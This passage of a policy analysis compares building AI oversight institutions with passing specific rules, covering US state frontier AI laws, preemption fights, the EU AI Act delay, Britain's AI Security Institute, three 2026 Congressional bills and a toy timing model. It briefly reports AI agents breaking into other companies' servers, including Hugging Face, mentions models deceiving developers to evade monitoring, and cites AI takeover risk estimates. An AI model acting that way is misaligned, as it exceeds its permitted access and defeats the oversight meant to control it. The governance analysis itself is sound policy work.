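The summer's break-ins exposed a gap in the law unrelated to compute. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event only if it causes actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone probably does not qualify. The law's drafters expected a loss of control to be an accident that hurt people, but the first prominent case was a break-in.

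New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Negotiations with the governor cut its maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the range in the bill that Salib defended. The final deal also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department is a promising home for the office because it is an experienced financial regulator, but the office has no record yet. In California, by contrast, bargaining removed a proposed new body but kept the duties on developers.

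Both laws have survived a series of attempts at preemption.

| When | Attempt | Federal safety rules offered in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | None | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | None agreed | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some federal funds | None | State frontier laws still in place |
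| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, with three years of preemption | Frontier rules and a statute for CAISI | Sponsors introduced a smaller bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption | Audits, incident reports and risk plans | No vote in either house |

The 99 to 1 vote was less decisive than it looks. Transformer reported that the committee had tied the moratorium to broadband funding to keep it eligible for the budget process, which limits such bills to fiscal matters. That gave senators who cared about rural internet access a reason to oppose it, apart from any views on AI. A new attempt followed within months, and in December 2025 the president tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists an article predicting that this one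 would fail in court.

In 2026 the supporters of preemption began to offer federal duties in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group still thought the June draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, which would have excluded a small company with a cheap and powerful model. The draft counted near misses as reportable incidents, which most state laws don't, but left out deceptive models, which state laws include. Its definition of catastrophic risk also dropped the states' requirement that the harm come from a "single incident". By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER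 Act* (2026) had restored that requirement and set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The December bills dropped preemption of stronger state laws altogether, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The state laws therefore survived, gave companies a reason to want a federal law, and gave federal legislators a minimum to improve on. Their success is limited evidence, though, because political control of California and New York has not changed, so neither law has yet faced a hostile government in its own state.

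### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. Most of the large American developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the legal duties still apply to it. The Commission could not fine developers for breaches during the first year of these duties, so it has had that power for only four months. A lack of fines in that time would prove little, since building a case against a large company usually takes longer.

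EU lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the bodies that write European technical standards missed their deadlines, so companies would have had no agreed ways of meeting them. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and industry and several governments supported it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

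The sixteen-month delay for most systems is a failure of working survival, though a milder one than repeal, since opponents would have to win another vote to extend it. It also counts against a simple rule-first strategy. Lawmakers had fixed the duty and the date but depended on other bodies to turn the "high-risk" requirements into something a company could check, and when those bodies ran late, lawmakers postponed the date. The duties on frontier models kept their original date, partly because the Commission needed only a code of practice, which its own experts produced within about a year.

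### Three British prime ministers

Britain created an AI institution first and has not yet passed a rule for frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, set up a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models, but no such law existed by December 2026. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and free speech to concentrate on crime and national security. The institute was still in place in November 2026, when Andy Burnham, also of Labour, was prime minister.

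Britain's AI Security Institute has more clearly survived as a working institution than its American counterpart. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. Within about a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, the institute published its own test results, which gave ministers an official British assessment of the new danger almost at once. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

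Both institutes opened in November 2023 and lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither has a statutory basis, and both need developers' consent for access. The main visible differences are that the British institute has more money and a friendlier government. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a generous budget and friendly ministers can do as much for an institute as legal protection, at least for a few years.

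The British institute's survival so far does not show that the model would withstand a government that opposed it. Labour had never opposed the institute, and the change from Starmer to Burnham happened within one party. A government that wanted to close it could do so without an act of Parliament. The institute also cannot block a model's release. If its testers found a model dangerous and the developer released it anyway, ministers could only object or look for a power in some other law.

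### Three bills in Congress

The three federal bills of December 2026 each combine a new institution with rules for developers. They differ in what the text fixes and in who does the testing, as Hashim and colleagues describe:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
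| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | Revised text |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Central rule | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Other notable provisions | Limits on the pace of capability growth, and liability for models' unintended actions | A full licensing system | Least prescriptive of the three |
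| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to solving the problem exposed over the summer. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, the stage at which several of the break-ins took place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors describe it as a floor for state protections, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs also says the act is built to adapt as the technology changes, which is accurate in that the regulator would set the standards.

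However, officials can choose not to use much of that flexibility. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use its powers over the pace of development and human oversight to ban fully automated AI research, but a director who disliked the SAFE AI Act could legally leave its most ambitious power unused. The soot standard held because the Clean Air Act required the EPA to set one, whereas the consumer bureau's examinations shrank because no law required a minimum number.

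Government testing would also make the law depend heavily on the agency's budget. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation, which would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. The point applies more strongly to a bill that would put evaluators inside every major developer. The other two bills would spread the work among private verifiers, who could continue if Congress cut the regulator's staff. Someone would still have to approve the verifiers and check their work. Under the MONITOR Act, no model could be released without approval, so an understaffed regulator could delay every release. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for more staff or for repeal.

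Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the law would consist mostly of the Commerce Secretary's discretion to stop a model in an emergency. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, a pace at which it would double five times during the wait. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem. CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards that do not yet exist, and Europe has just had problems from imposing duties before standards were ready. The simplest duties, such as reporting incidents, could start sooner because they would not need much preparation.

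None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form this year. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, about a month after Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Democratic Congress, where Maria Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she published principles that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). President Trump would still have to sign any law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is not sponsoring the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

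Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, four months before the next presidential election. The regulator would have had its main powers for about six months when the next president took office.

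## When does each strategy deserve more effort?

The choice between building institutions and winning specific rules depends heavily on how much time is left, how ready legislators are to act, and how well anyone can foresee the danger. For example, a regulator that gets its main powers in July 2028 would seem like a reasonable start to someone who expects dangerous AI in 2035, but too late to someone who expects it in 2027.

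### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of work to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) depends on when people do it. One reason to wait is that people understand distant threats less clearly and so target their work less accurately, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the real problem lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway.

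Other considerations favour starting early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting people now might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some tasks also have to be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this consideration mattered.

Ord concluded that early effort should go mostly into setting direction and building general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed people, and that most targeted work should come later. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. Both figures are rough guesses.

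Ord's argument extends fairly well to agencies and statutes, though Ord didn't compare them. A public body with skilled staff is a general-purpose resource and a rule with a fixed trigger is a targeted one, so the argument favours institutions when the danger is distant and rules when it is close. Ord made an exception for early targeted work that teaches people something or attracts them to the cause, and a modest early bill could do both.

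In 2014 Ord expected most AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years away. By March 2026, his *Broad Timelines* gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and about a one in five chance of arrival within five. He advises governments to hedge against early arrival, when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety probably neglect projects that need five years or more to pay off. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that it comes too late.

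The same essay divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting transformative AI soon, into presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Even on this forecast, a policy adopted now to address transformative AI has a 72% chance of facing at least one presidential election before that AI arrives.

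### The value of deciding later

Option value is the value of being able to choose after learning more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main danger is equally likely to be biological misuse or loss of control, and that advocates can win a rule against only one of them. The rule is worth 10 if they guess right and nothing if they guess wrong, so its expected value is 5. An agency could respond to either danger, though less effectively, and is worth 7 in both cases. Its expected value is 2 higher because advocates don't have to guess the danger in advance.

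The agency loses this advantage if the danger arrives before it has learned which one it faces. If q is the chance of that, the agency is the better choice when

7 × (1 − q) > 5,

which means q must be below about 29%.

Ord doubts that the learning will come in time. He expects the uncertainty about AI to last until events are under way, when only crude responses will be left. That is a good reason to build capacity before the evidence is clear, but not to postpone every binding duty until then. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also uses Anthropic's Mythos model to make the case for building capacity early. It argues that without more technical staff and standard ways to evaluate models, officials could have to choose between a crackdown and acceptance at the next such jump in AI capabilities.

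### A model with invented numbers

A small model can combine the chance of success with delay, obsolescence and repeal. All its inputs are invented, and it assumes that the same effort could go into either strategy. One unit is the protection a working rule gives in a year.

The rule has a 30% chance of passing and works from the first year. Each year it runs a 30% risk that technology makes it obsolete and a 10% risk that opponents repeal it, so its chance of lasting another year is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The institution has a 50% chance of creation. It does nothing useful for two years while it hires, and then gives 0.8 a year. It has a 5% yearly risk of obsolescence and a 15% risk that opponents close or disable it, both running from the start, so it lasts another year with probability 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075. The expected totals are:

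rule = 0.3 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …)

institution = 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.8075² + 0.8075³ + …)

The rule's sum has one term for each year. The institution's starts in year three.

| Years counted | Rule | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.11 |

The institution overtakes the rule in about year six. By then the rule has given nearly all the protection it ever will, because only about a tenth of rules that passed would still be working.

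These totals suit harms that happen every year, such as cyberattacks. For a single catastrophe, only the protection in place on the day matters. In year three alone, the institution is worth 0.26 and the rule 0.12, so the institution offers more protection against a single catastrophe as soon as it starts work.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | 3 years: rule / institution | 5 years | 10 years |
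|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 1.11 |
| Rule takes a year to start | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 1.11 |
| Rule's chance of passing is 15% | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 1.11 |
| Institution starts after one year | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 1.43 |
| Institution is worth 0.4 a year | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 0.55 |
| Opponents disable it at 30% a year | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.51 |

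Delay has a large effect on the five-year result. Assuming that the rule starts immediately is too optimistic, since New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. The assumed two-year delay for the institution is also too long for a body that already exists, such as CAISI, where advocates would be asking for money and a statute.

Over ten years, the institution's lead depends on its politics, and it disappears once the yearly risk of closure or disablement reaches about 21%. Agencies in Lewis's data ended at an average rate of only 3.8% a year, but an agency can be disabled without ending, as when the consumer bureau lost most of its activity. The 0.4 row fits a testing body that officials bypass in a crisis, as they seem to have done with CAISI in 2026.

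The two strategies can also be combined, which the model leaves out. Suppose an existing agency keeps the rule's threshold and tests up to date, and this cuts the risk of obsolescence from 30% to 10% a year. The rule's five-year total then rises from 0.73 to about 1.03, more than either strategy gives alone. If the agency starts this work only in year three, the total is about 0.78. Most of the gain comes from maintaining the rule from the beginning, which is a reason to give the job to a body that already has staff.

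### If the danger is less than three years away

Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is among the best-known people who expect danger soon. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down.

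For people who share this view, a new agency is a poor first choice. Over a one-year horizon, the agency contributes nothing in the model, while the rule contributes 0.30 if it takes effect immediately, which few laws do. The faster tools are powers officials already hold, company commitments and executive orders, such as the one that followed Mythos.

Christiano specifically asks developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argues that if rivals can steal the models, a developer that later wants to slow down for safety would give up too much by doing so. He admitted that few people share his view of a pause.

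Even on these odds, superintelligence has a two in three chance of not arriving within the year, so it matters what someone expects after that. Suppose the danger comes after one year with probability one third, and otherwise after three years. In the model, the rule then gets 0.51 and the institution 0.17. If the longer wait is ten years instead of three, the rule gets 0.64 and the institution 0.74. A one in three chance of disaster next year is therefore not enough by itself to favour rules, and Christiano's three-year warning does more to favour them.

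He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. This is a case for quickly adding people to existing bodies, which US law already allows. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, lists ways to do this, including appointing experts directly, borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, and using a reserve corps.

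### If there is more time

At Ord's median of 2038, twelve years away, the institution scores 1.20 in the model and the rule scores 0.81. A longer wait also makes present-day details less reliable. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, using different methods, under a president we can't yet predict. He is less keen on plans that depend on today's arrangements, and a threshold based on today's training methods is one such plan.

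But three presidential elections will take place before 2038, so advocates with long timelines have reason to put as much effort into protecting an institution, through a statute and required duties, as into creating it.

Ord's wide interval makes it unwise to plan for a single date. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Christiano gave his estimate after the run of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, and cited them among his reasons. Someone who gives equal odds to a danger three years away and one ten years away gets 0.71 for the rule and 0.69 for the institution, which is a tie given how rough the inputs are. The best division of effort for the whole field probably includes both, even if each organisation specialises.

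### Policy windows

The 30% chance of passing a rule is an average over quiet and busy years. The chance varies so much because, in the political scientist John Kingdon's account, policy changes when three things come together: people see a condition as a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood and the people in office favour action. This opening is called a policy window. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* applies the idea to AI and draws the usual lesson that windows are brief and unpredictable, and that groups with refined proposals and good contacts shape the resulting policies.

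Prepared text has an advantage because drafting takes months and the pressure to act may last weeks. In early June 2026, less than two months after Mythos, the White House issued its executive order, OpenAI published its federal blueprint the next day, and the Great American AI Act draft appeared at about the same time, as Khan notes. By September, Lehane (2026) was asking for "meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Congress still passed nothing before the election. The new Congress that meets in January will at least partly change the political conditions.

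In the model, a window can reverse the ten-year result and put the rule ahead of the institution. Suppose a crisis raises the rule's chance of passing from 30% to 60% and the institution's chance of creation to 70%. The ten-year totals become 1.61 for the rule and 1.55 for the institution. The crisis helps the rule more because the rule's chance started lower and had more room to rise.

Keeping draft legislation ready makes sense only if a crisis is fairly likely. In May and June 2026, the experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance of one by then. Smaller shocks can also open policy windows, as Mythos did.

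A bill drafted in advance can also turn out to be the wrong one. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* compares the hope for a warning event with France's response to Germany in the 1930s. The French saw the German threat and intensified work on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts suited to the previous war, and in 1940 German forces went around it. A drafted bill goes out of date as fast as an enacted law, so someone has to keep revising it. Events can also narrow what gets adopted, as Mythos did with Executive Order 14409.

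Leicht (2024) argued earlier, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, that advocates wasted the political opportunity ChatGPT created. They pressed for binding rules against dangers that had not yet appeared, so the burdens came immediately and the benefits later, and they united their opponents. He thought the AI safety institutes were the real success, because they met little resistance and would have credibility when the next opportunity came.

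Events over the next two years support about half of this argument. Britain's institute gained credibility, but the American one had no clear role when Mythos arrived, and California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws despite the opposition Leicht described. He also concedes that his argument is weaker if capabilities jump abruptly, because no smaller disasters would come first as warnings.

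Crisis planning involves more than legislation. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* urges people in the field to write detailed plans for the moment when AI suddenly dominates politics, as the pandemic did in 2020. It reports that some people said such planning had helped them respond when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

### What people in the field prefer

No one has surveyed the field directly on the choice between institutions and rules. The closest early attempt was Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and drew 107 responses. Its questions covered respondents' overall plans for managing advanced AI and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. Rethink Priorities releases the summary of results only on request and under a sharing policy, so the answers have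 had little public scrutiny. One of the researchers later commented that the survey predated ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed, which makes it a poor guide to current opinion.

Later surveys show strong agreement about what developers should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, every safety measure had a feasibility rating of at least 91%.

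Experts are much less hopeful about getting governments to require these things. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts in January and February 2025 using the Delphi method, in which the same panel answers over several rounds. Of 11 kinds of legal measure, the panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary standards, as the most promising. It rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years. The survey took place as President Trump took office, and by December 2026 Congress had three bills much stronger than the panel had expected, though none had passed. A similar panel today might be less pessimistic.

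*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, is the most recent survey of the AI safety field. Its 59 respondents were all attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033. They most often said that advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations needed much more money and people. Only 15% chose technical safety research. One respondent wanted to prepare so that a crisis short of catastrophe leads to a good response.

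Commenters on the survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views. One guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The survey shows that one influential group wants more political work, but advocacy and governance could each serve either strategy.

### Putting the steps in order

Much of this suggests a sequence. Advocates would first win rules requiring companies to report tests and incidents. Such rules cost companies little, and the RAND panel's preference for disclosure suggests they are achievable. A public body would then use the reports to learn which measurements predict danger, and stronger rules would set limits based on what it learned.

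Marsh sets out a similar order for the United States over the next two or three years. He says government needs to understand the subject first, so he proposes a small joint committee of Congress that would last about two years, with its own staff and the power to subpoena AI companies. Next he proposes a register of advanced chips and an agreement with China to be open about AI progress and let each other check large data centres. The agreement would not limit either country, but it would make it possible to verify later limits. Meanwhile, engineers would develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

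He wants this work to start early because some of it has long lead times. Converting data centres quickly would require an agency with a few thousand trained installers and auditors, and the number of unregistered chips grows each year. Ord's point about work that has to happen in order applies more clearly here than to research.

A sequence can stop after its first step, as it did when California passed the reporting duties without the board that might have used the reports. A sequence is also slow. If each of the three steps took 18 months, the stronger rules would arrive after four and a half years.

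One bill could contain all three steps, each with its own start date. The stronger duties would take effect by default, as the Montreal Protocol's cuts did. The bill would also need a simpler fallback duty in case the technical standards ran late, as they did in Europe. That duty could be an outside audit of the developer against its own published safety plan.
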